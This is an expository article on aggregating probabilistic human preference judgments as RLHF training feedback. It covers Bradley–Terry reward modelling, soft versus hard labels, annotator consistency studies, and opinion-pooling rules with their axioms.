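# Aggregating Probabilistic Human Opinions as Training Feedback for AI Alignment

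## What is probabilistic feedback, and where does it enter training?

Probabilistic feedback is a kind of human judgment used to train AI systems, chiefly large language models. A person compares a model's answers and reports how strongly they favour each one, for example "70% for A and 30% for B". If there are more than two answers, the person divides 100% among them. It is more common to ask only which of two answers the person prefers and to store that choice as a hard label. A soft label records how strongly the person favours one answer over the other as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 puts all the weight on the first answer and 0 puts it all on the second, so "70% for A" becomes 0.7.

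Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the fullest version of the idea in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. In their scheme, each annotator (a person who judges model outputs to produce training feedback) gives a probabilistic opinion, which is a set of probabilities over the candidate answers that sums to 1. A pooling rule, such as a plain average, then merges several annotators' opinions into one. Park and colleagues proved theorems about the pooling but ran no experiments on their pooling algorithm, so most practical knowledge of such feedback comes from related work on graded scales and soft labels.

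### The training pipeline

The feedback enters through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences. Developers begin with a model that predicts text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then sample two answers to the same prompt and ask an annotator to choose between them, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from the public dataset PRISM. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer.

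Developers gather a great many such comparisons (Meta's team collected over a million for *Llama 2* (2023)) and use them to fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that returns a single score for a prompt and an answer. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting from where it started:

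maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer written by the language model π, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets how strongly π is penalized for diverging from π_ref. The size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign. At the optimum, the odds of writing A instead of B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/τ), so a reward model that exaggerates the gap between two nearly equal answers will make the language model favor one of them much too strongly.

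To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between rewards counts. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and so, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out, comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality.

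The Plackett–Luce model extends this to several answers. The probability that someone picks answer j from a list is exp(r(j)) divided by the sum of exp(r(k)) over every answer k on the list. The model treats a full ranking as a series of such picks, each from the answers that remain. Suppose an annotator gives 50% to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. These probabilities determine the reward gap between every pair of answers. The reward of A exceeds that of B by log(0.5/0.3), about 0.51, and the reward of B exceeds that of C by log(0.3/0.2), about 0.41. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 0.5 for picking A first, times 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) for picking B from the remaining two, which equals 0.30.

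### What 70% does to the reward gap

For two answers, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts a preference probability p into a reward gap equal to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 70% gives a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Training reaches that value by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a label z and a reward gap g = r(A) − r(B) is

loss = −z · log σ(g) − (1 − z) · log σ(−g)

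The same formula covers hard labels (z is 0 or 1) and soft ones. Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − z. With z = 0.7, the slope is zero where σ(g) = 0.7, at a gap of 0.85, and the loss is higher at any other gap. With z = 1, the slope is σ(g) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap, so raising A's score further above B's always lowers the loss.

| Reward gap g | Loss with hard label (z = 1) | Loss with soft label (z = 0.7) |
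|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.949 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.802 |

Hard labels are less of a problem than this suggests. If ten people judge the same pair and seven choose A, the average of their ten hard-label losses equals the soft-label loss at 0.7, so the runaway gap arises only when all the labels on a pair agree. That is always the case with one label per pair, which is cheap and common. But a reward model scores thousands of similar pairs with the same parameters, so when annotators choose differently on similar pairs, the effects of their labels partly cancel. Developers also stop training early. Meta's team trained the *Llama 2* reward models for a single pass over the data because longer training could lead to overfitting.

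Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) provides direct evidence that the cancelling works. It tested reward models trained on hard labels alone, checking whether people preferred the higher-scored of two answers a fraction σ(g) of the time when the scores differed by g. The match was very close for models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. So hard labels in large numbers can convey probabilities. A soft label puts more of that information into each judgment, which should matter most when judgments are scarce.

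Some developers skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective above has a known best solution, a language model that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Solving this for r expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives direct preference optimization (DPO). For a pair in which A won, its loss is

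−log σ( β · [ log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)) ] )

with β in the place of τ. The quantity inside σ is the reward gap under another name, so "70% for A" again sets a target of 0.85. Meta's team used β = 0.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that setting the bracket would have to reach about 8.5, which means that the odds of writing A over B grow roughly 4,800-fold from the starting model. That sounds drastic, but these are probabilities of whole answers, each a few hundred word fragments long, and they are minute to begin with.

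### Four meanings of "70% for A"

The arithmetic treats 0.7 as a number with one meaning. People who say "70% for A" may have any of four things in mind.

A rater who gives answer A 70% may be *uncertain* which answer is better and think there is a 70% chance that it is A. They may be describing a *frequency*, meaning that they would choose A seven times in ten if shown the same pair repeatedly. They may be reporting the *strength* of their preference, with 70% for a mild preference and 95% for a strong one. Or they may be estimating the *share* of some population that would prefer A.

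The question about the South African president shows how much these can differ. An annotator who half remembers the news might be 70% sure that Ramaphosa holds the office. The numbers below are invented but plausible.

| Meaning | Question to the annotator | Number for GPT-4's answer | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How sure are you that this answer is better? | 70% | 0.85 |
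| Frequency | How often would you choose it, if asked repeatedly? | 100% | no finite value |
| Strength | If you are right, how much better is it? | 95% | 2.94 |
| Share | How many users would prefer it? | 85% | 1.73 |

She would pick Ramaphosa every time, because the more likely name is always the better bet. The 95% reflects her view that a wrong name makes an answer nearly worthless. She also supposes that some users would prefer a bare name to a hedged paragraph, even if the name is out of date. Her four replies about this one pair are all honest, but each would train a different reward model.

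Bradley–Terry models choices, so its probability is most naturally read as a frequency. That frequency depends on both the quality of the answers and the care of the annotator. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common extension that multiplies the reward gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator. With a true gap of 0.85, an annotator with a parameter of 2 chooses A 84% of the time, while one with a parameter of 0.5 chooses A only 60% of the time.

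Researchers use soft labels to mean different things, often without noting the difference. Park and colleagues ask for a distribution that indicates how much the annotator likes each answer, which is strength of preference. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the average of several sampled votes. That average is a frequency if one person casts all the votes and a share if different people do. Liu, Pan and colleagues explicitly mean a share in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024). They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population prefers that answer.

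Their mathematics depends on this choice. It rests on the single assumption that the labels of randomly drawn annotators average out to the share of the population that prefers A. They call this the wisdom of the crowd and describe it as no stricter than what everyone already assumes about hard labels. For hard labels it holds almost by construction, since if 70% of people prefer A, then 70% of honest votes go to A. The assumption is stricter for graded labels. Suppose seven people in ten like A slightly and report 0.6, while the other three dislike it intensely and report 0.05. The average is 0.435, which is below one half even though most people prefer A. Someone who cares about intensity may well want that result, but it is not the share of people who prefer A, and a reward model trained on it will not predict votes.

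Equal approval shares can also reflect very different strengths of opinion. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each win 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions on the abortion policy could cluster at the extremes while opinions on the traffic policy stay near the middle.

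### What large pipelines collect, and what they keep

None of the large developers discussed here asks annotators for a percentage, but several ask for more than a choice of the better response. Kagrecha and colleagues list well-known projects that used scales of 3 to 19 points. They also examined five openly documented language-model pipelines and found that all five reduced the graded answers to two or three values before training their reward models. WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system, kept "no preference" as a label of 0.5, while the other four discarded ties and near-ties.

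Anthropic's 2022 interface had eight positions, four on each side and none in the middle. The researchers excluded every comparison at the weakest level and treated the rest "as binary and of equal weight". Meta's Llama 3 team did much the same with a four-level scale: significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better. For both the reward model and DPO, they kept only the pairs in the top two levels and used only which response won. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this wasteful because it discards judgments that annotators spent time on and erases the difference between "significantly better" and "better" in the rest.

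Meta had earlier used the grades in training. The loss in *Llama 2* subtracts a margin m from the reward gap, −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m), with a larger m for pairs that annotators judged further apart. Meta found that this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clearly separated pairs, but removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". A margin differs from a soft label, which sets a finite target for the gap. The margin loss, like the loss for an ordinary hard label, keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the two scores apart even when the annotator found the pair almost equal. Meta's results therefore don't show whether soft labels would also have stopped helping.

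The argument for discarding weak preferences is that they are noisy, but low agreement can also reflect divided opinion. *Llama 2* reports that, on Meta's own helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of the lowest level, "negligibly better / unsure". The last figure is close to chance, which seems to support discarding those pairs. Yet if people in general split 55 to 45 on them, no reward model could agree with a randomly chosen annotator much more than 55% of the time. A soft label of 0.55 would train the model to give the two answers nearly equal scores, whereas discarding the pair loses that information. The lowest level is also hard to interpret, because it covers both annotators who are confident that the difference is tiny and those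 who have no idea which answer is better.

Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes the same kind of four-level scale but uses a soft-label loss, which aims for a higher preference probability when the annotator's stated preference is stronger. Apple's team wrote that this worked better than the margin loss of *Llama 2*. The report makes this comparison in one sentence and gives no figures, so it is some evidence that soft labels can work in a production system but little evidence of how much they help. The annotators chose a level of strength, not a probability, and the developers turned the levels into training targets.

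Later documents add little. In the 2025 version of his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert wrote that the most common practice was to reduce graded data to chosen and rejected answers, and that training on the magnitude of preferences had not become standard. In the current online edition, he describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows how the newest models balance human judgments against judgments by other AI systems. In their April 2026 survey, Liu, Shi and Sun still write the standard loss with one winner and one loser per pair.

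Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), gives more detail on where human feedback now matters. The team again trained a reward model with "a preference loss function". They call it similar to the previous version's but don't specify whether they kept the soft labels. They didn't need a reward model for mathematics or for scientific reasoning about images, because a program can check the answers. They used it for the other prompts, where the goal was general human preference. Human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30% of a random sample of the team's preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure.

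## Can people state their preferences as reliable probabilities?

People disagree about which answer is better, and they also change their minds. Developers can rely on an annotator's soft label only if she would give roughly the same number next week and the number means what the training formula assumes.

### Ways to ask

The most direct way to get a probability from an annotator is to ask for a percentage, which they type into a box or set with a slider. Researchers use the same kind of scale for ratings that are not probabilities. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how harmful a request was from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and one about trafficking children as the example for 100.

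A verbal scale, with grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", is easier to answer, but the developer then has to assign a number to each grade. Dividing 100 points among several answers, as Park and colleagues propose, is tedious when there are many. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) collected probabilities for what a photograph showed. They asked only for the most likely category, an optional second choice, a probability for each, and any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that person hadn't ruled out.

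In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators about other people's preferences rather than their own: "If you asked 10 people, how many would prefer answer A". An annotator who prefers A can still answer that only two of the ten would.

A developer can also estimate someone's probability without asking for a number, by showing her the same pair several times and counting her choices. This is slow and imprecise. If she would choose one option 70% of the time, ten showings give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and that assumes she forgets her earlier choices each time.

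### From "slightly better" to a number

Developers who use a verbal scale have to choose a numerical value for each grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three existing conventions. The last column of the table below converts the paper's example soft labels into reward gaps.

| Grade | Margin tried for *Llama 2* | Loss weight in HelpSteer2 | Example soft label | Target reward gap |
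|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The weights come from work on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. They make a strong preference count up to three times as much as a weak one during training but, like a margin, they don't set a target for the reward gap. With soft labels, someone has to pick that target. The guideline from Liu and colleagues puts "slightly better" at 75%, but their plain-language summary for the ICML 2025 conference puts it at 60%. Both numbers are only examples, but the target reward gap is 1.10 at 75% and 0.41 at 60%.

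Afsharrad and colleagues would rather learn the values from the grades themselves. They place cut points along the scale of reward gaps and assume that

P(grade is k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − g)

where g is the reward gap and ζ_k is the cut point just above grade k. Suppose there are five grades, from "much worse" to "much better", with cut points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For a pair with a gap of 0.85, the formula predicts "much better" 24% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, "about the same" 21%, "slightly worse" 15% and "much worse" 5%. Training adjusts the rewards and the cut points together until the predictions fit the grades that annotators gave. On new comparisons, the models of Afsharrad and colleagues came within one grade of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

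This removes the need to guess what a grade is worth on average. It doesn't help much if annotators use the scale differently, because everyone shares one set of cut points. If one person says "much better" where another says "slightly better", the fitted cut points are a compromise that matches neither person's usage.

### When do individual errors cancel?

Developers might not need each number to be right, so long as the errors cancel. That is the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption of Liu and colleagues, who also call it marginal unbiasedness. In symbols:

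E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

The left side is the average label Z for answers y₁ and y₂ to the prompt x, and the right side is the share of the population that prefers y₁. The two must match on every pair, so labels that are too high on one pair can't offset labels that are too low on another.

Liu and colleagues support the assumption with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the competitors were all estimating the same quantity, whereas an annotator who reports how strongly she likes an answer isn't estimating what share of people prefer it.

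Even annotators who try to estimate the share can break the condition. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A, that every annotator knows this, and that the scale offers only "worse" (0), "same" (0.5) and "better" (1). The closest grade to 0.7 is "same", so they all choose it and the average is 0.5. The condition would hold if 40% of them chose "better" and 60% chose "same", but nothing in the instructions would make them split that way. A finer scale reduces this error, since the nearest grade is at most half a step away.

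People may also assume that others share their tastes. With the same 70–30 split, if everyone thinks 90% of people agree with them, the average label is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Plain votes from the same people would average 0.70, so asking for probabilities makes the estimate slightly worse here. Overconfidence can instead raise the average. If all the annotators recognise that A is the favourite but put its share at 90%, the average is 0.90. The average is also biased if the annotators' tastes differ from the users', or if the annotators share a habit such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Adding annotators won't fix any of these problems, because the average converges to the wrong number.

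### Asking the same person twice

Collins and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether individuals can supply soft labels. They recruited 248 people online, who gave 6,200 labels for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Earlier annotators had disagreed on most of these images. Each participant saw 27 images, two of which were repeats. About 7% of people changed their top category on the repeat. Among those who kept it, the probability they gave changed by 6% on average.

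That is encouraging, though preferences don't have correct labels as photographs do. The repeats were also in the same batch, so people could easily remember their first answers.

Preferences look less steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants used a five-point scale to compare answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs they had first called "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for "slightly better". Stronger preferences should be more consistent if the grades are meaningful, but with so few comparisons the difference between the two grades could be chance. The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences because the weaker ones were so inconsistent.

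In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty annotators chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the switch in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences when asked. Poor memory could also explain the result, since participants could no longer see both responses and had little reason to memorise them. Either way, an annotator's written reasons are a poor check on her label.

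Unreliable labels on close pairs can badly damage a reward model, even though the two answers are close in quality. Wu trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

A person can also rate consistently but use the scale differently from other people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Each person's ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order, but agreement between people on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. We can't tell from these ratings whether people perceived different amounts of similarity or attached different numbers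 to the same perception. Collins and colleagues raise the same worry about probabilities, since two annotators may not mean the same thing by "50%".

There is little direct evidence on overconfidence or rounding in preference labels. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have found biases in how people judge probabilities, but argue that forcing someone to give a single answer only hides more of her uncertainty. Rounding changes the target reward gap more when the probability is close to 0% or 100%. Rounding 52% to 50% lowers the gap by 0.08, while rounding 97% to 95% lowers it from 3.48 to 2.94, and rounding 97% to 100% makes it infinite.

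### Inconsistent raters and the 18.6% figure

In their ICML 2026 position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgment of whether the prompt is harmful.

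The data come from PluriHarms, for which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the threshold. Compared with draws from the whole group, draws from the consistent half reversed the result for 17 prompts (11.3%) and draws from the inconsistent half reversed it for 11. The 18.7% in the abstract seems to be the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150. If so, it overstates the effect of filtering out the inconsistent raters.

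"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random selections of her own ratings. By this measure, someone who gave 90 to every privacy prompt and varied elsewhere would count as consistent, while someone who carefully separated mild privacy risks from serious ones might not. Li and colleagues had also filled the dataset with borderline prompts, on which a five-person vote can easily go either way. Using a random half of the raters would therefore reverse some results too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

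Their finding about averages is better supported. The consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the inconsistent half, so filtering for consistency makes the pooled judgment stricter as well as less noisy. They leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues also searched the conversation dataset PRISM for people who had scored an identical reply more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the 25 can't be used to estimate how common such responses are. PRISM's participants also rated replies within whole conversations, so earlier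 messages may have affected their scores.

The wording of both items and instructions can also affect people's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of PluriHarms prompts they considered equivalent and found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The comparison used only three pairs of prompts, however, and a rater could reasonably see a difference in some of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which rephrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

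### How much longer does it take?

Park and colleagues say that developers could collect probability vectors without adding too much to the annotators' workload, but they neither measure the added work nor cite a measurement of it. No published study appears to compare how long annotators take to give percentages with how long they take to make plain choices on the same pairs of model answers.

The closest figures come from Collins and colleagues, whose participants took a median of 32 seconds to give each soft label. In the earlier CIFAR-10H project, people took about 1.8 seconds to give a hard label for the same images. Collins and colleagues used about 6 people per image and CIFAR-10H used about 51, so soft labels took 192 seconds of human time per image and hard labels took 92. Image classifiers trained on the two sets performed about equally well. Soft labels therefore needed fewer people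 but more total time, which could still be worthwhile when annotators are rare specialists.

Collins and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities were worth collecting. When they kept each person's top two categories but split the weight equally between them, the classifier's error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 1.300. Using the stated probabilities lowered it to 1.287, but collecting them was estimated to double annotation time. They count this 0.013 reduction as a benefit, though the uncertainty on each figure is at least 0.06. Label smoothing, an automatic method that takes a little weight from the chosen category and spreads it evenly over all ten, needed no extra human time. It did better than the human soft labels on some measures and worse on others.

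The extra time should be proportionally smaller for language model feedback, because reading two long answers takes far longer than glancing at a photograph. Collins and colleagues' task involved up to five inputs, at about 6.4 seconds each. If comparing two answers takes a minute, one extra input of that length would add about 11%, though this is a guess based on a different task. Dividing points among several answers would take longer, because the annotator has to weigh each one against the others.

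### What can be checked

Calibration is easy to define for a forecast. If someone gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. But when an annotator says she favours A by 70%, no later event proves her right or wrong.

A developer can get around this by asking a question that does have an outcome, such as how other people would vote. Padmakumar and colleagues collected such forecasts from three annotators on 150 pairs and averaged them. They write that this gave more reliable results than asking the annotators for their own preferences, but give no figures. Polling a hundred users on a sample of the pairs would show whether the forecasts were calibrated.

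If the number is supposed to be a frequency, the developer can compare it with repeated choices. Suppose an annotator picks her usual favourite with probability p each time she sees a pair, regardless of what she chose before. She then picks the same side twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The overall agreement of 68.0% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to p = 0.80, with p = 0.85 for "much better" and p = 0.71 for "slightly better". These are rough estimates from ten people, and they assume that all pairs within a grade are equally close. But they suggest that a soft label of 0.95 for "much better" would be too high if it is meant to predict the annotator's own choices.

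A stated strength of preference can't be compared with a poll or a count of outcomes, so researchers can only test whether people are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give similar answers at different times, under different wordings, with the responses in a different order, and across items that involve the same value. If people state probabilities, researchers can also check whether the numbers fit together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who puts 70% on A over B and 70% on B over C should put about 84% on A over C, because the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Someone who says 70% again is either inconsistent or using the numbers in a way that the model does not describe.

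The simplest of these tests, repeating items, is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to find people who answer at random but not to rank the rest. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

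Consistency tests also miss people who reliably answer a different question from the one the developer intended. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the instructions and checking statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

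## Which rules turn several probabilities into one?

Suppose three annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt and put the probability that A is better at 90%, 60% and 20%. A developer who wants one label for the pair has to combine these numbers, and common rules give results ranging from 53% to 100%.

Statisticians developed most of the theory for combining probabilities with forecasts in mind. The classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), describes the problem as combining experts' uncertainty about some quantity of interest. An annotator's 70% may not express uncertainty about a fact, so some arguments for particular rules apply to preference labels better than others do.

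### The rules

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average:

pool(a) = w₁P₁(a) + … + wₙPₙ(a)

Here Pᵢ(a) is the probability that annotator i gives to answer a, and the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. With equal weights, pooling the three annotators' probabilities gives (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.57. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits this rule to a 1961 paper by Stone and calls it the prevalent method for combining forecasts.

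The geometric pool multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents, and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

pool(a) = P₁(a)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(a)^wₙ / (the sum of this product over all answers)

The geometric mean of the three probabilities for A is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.476. For B, it is the cube root of 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.317. Dividing 0.476 by the total of 0.794 gives A a pooled probability of 0.60. With only two answers, averaging the log-odds gives the same result more quickly, because it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The annotators' odds on A are 9, 1.5 and 0.25, whose geometric mean is 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the same as averaging the annotators' reward gaps.

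The median is the middle value, here 0.60. With more than two possible answers, the medians may not sum to 1, in which case they need to be rescaled. If three annotators each put 80% on a different answer and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every answer is 10%, and rescaling turns each into a third.

Majority vote ignores how strongly each annotator favours an option. Two of the three annotators favour A, so A wins and the label is 1. Using the share of votes as the label instead gives 0.67.

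Park and colleagues place several rules in a single family, the power pools, with one parameter α:

pool(a) ∝ (P₁(a)^α + … + Pₙ(a)^α)^(1/α)

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to sum to 1. Setting α = 1 gives the linear pool with equal weights. As α approaches 0, P^α gets close to 1 + α·log P, so the formula approaches an average of logarithms, which gives the geometric pool. When α is very large, the highest probability for each answer dominates, which gives the maximum rule. When α is very negative, the lowest dominates, which gives the minimum rule. Setting α = −1 gives a harmonic average, which is 0.64 for the three annotators. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) study the weighted version of this family, called Hölder pooling, in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*.

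The minimum rule takes the lowest probability anyone gave each answer, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives A 0.67 rather than 0.2. The maximum rule does the same with the highest probabilities, 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, and gives A 0.53. With two answers, both rules depend only on the highest and lowest probabilities given to A. In an example from Park and colleagues, one annotator gives A 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The minimum rule gives A one third, however many other annotators there are. With 99 others, the linear pool would give A 0.204.

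All these rules favour A in the first example, but they disagree about the winner if the annotators give A 1%, 70% and 80%.

| Rule | Opinions 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | Opinions 0.01, 0.7, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Maximum (α = ∞) | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Linear (α = 1) | 0.57 | 0.503 |
| Geometric (α = 0) | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Minimum (α = −∞) | 0.67 | 0.05 |

If two people mildly prefer A and a third is almost certain about B, giving A a probability of only 1%, the linear pool gives A just over one half (0.503). The geometric pool gives A 0.31, clearly favouring B, because 1% means odds of 99 to 1 against A. If the third person had said 0.1%, the linear pool would fall only to 0.500, but the geometric pool would fall to 0.17. This sensitivity is a drawback of the geometric pool because few people can tell 1% from 0.1% when they judge an answer.

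A stated probability of 0% is worse still, because the geometric pool then gives that answer 0% too, even if every other annotator thinks it likely. If one annotator gives A 0% and another gives B 0%, both products are zero and the pool is undefined. A developer can replace every 0% with some small number, but that number, which no annotator chose, may then decide which answer wins.

### What should pooling preserve?

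Researchers often compare pooling rules by checking which axioms (properties a good rule should have) each one satisfies. Four axioms are especially common.

*Unanimity preservation* requires that if everyone gives the same probabilities, the pool returns those probabilities. The power pools and the median satisfy it. Majority vote does not, because it gives a label of 1 when three annotators all say 70%.

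*Zero preservation* requires that if everyone gives an answer 0%, its pooled probability is also 0%. All the rules above satisfy this whenever they give a result.

*Eventwise independence* requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities people gave that event. An event can be a single answer, such as "C is best", or a group of them, such as "A or B is best". The linear pool satisfies this axiom because it averages each event separately. The geometric pool fails it because of the rescaling. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), illustrate the failure with weather forecasts, and the same numbers work for answers. Suppose two annotators each give C 50%. One gives A 17% and B 33%, and the other does the reverse. The geometric pool gives C about 51.5%, but it would have given C exactly 50% if the developer had grouped A and B together as "not C".

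In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) give a practical argument for eventwise independence. Under a rule that satisfies it, whoever draws up the list of events cannot change one event's pooled probability by adding or removing others. They also point out that, while it seems reasonable for the group's probability of snow to depend only on the probabilities people assign to snow, there is less reason to apply this to an artificial combination such as "snow or wind".

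*External Bayesianity* requires that when everyone receives the same new information, the result is the same whether people update before the developer pools their probabilities or the developer pools first and then updates the pool. To update, each person multiplies the probability of each option by the same factor L, which measures how well the information fits that option, and then rescales. The geometric pool satisfies this axiom because L enters the product as L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ, which equals L when the weights sum to 1.

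For preference labels, the simplest case is removing an answer from the list. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, rate answers A, B and C, and the developer then discards C because it contains a copyrighted passage.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Ben | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Linear pool | 19% | 31% | 50% |

Ana favours A over B by four to one, and Ben favours B over A by two to one. If the developer pools their probabilities linearly and then drops C, A gets 19/(19 + 31) = 38%. If the developer drops C first, Ana's probability for A becomes 80% and Ben's becomes 33%, which average to 57%. With the linear pool, the order of the steps therefore determines whether A or B is more probable. The geometric pool gives A 59% in either order.

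Elkin and Pettigrew argue that violating external Bayesianity may not be so bad. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then learn that Sugar won. Daniel made the better prediction, so his opinion about today's race arguably now deserves more weight. The linear pool makes this adjustment automatically. Raiffa proved in 1968 that updating a linear pool multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave the evidence, then rescales the weights.

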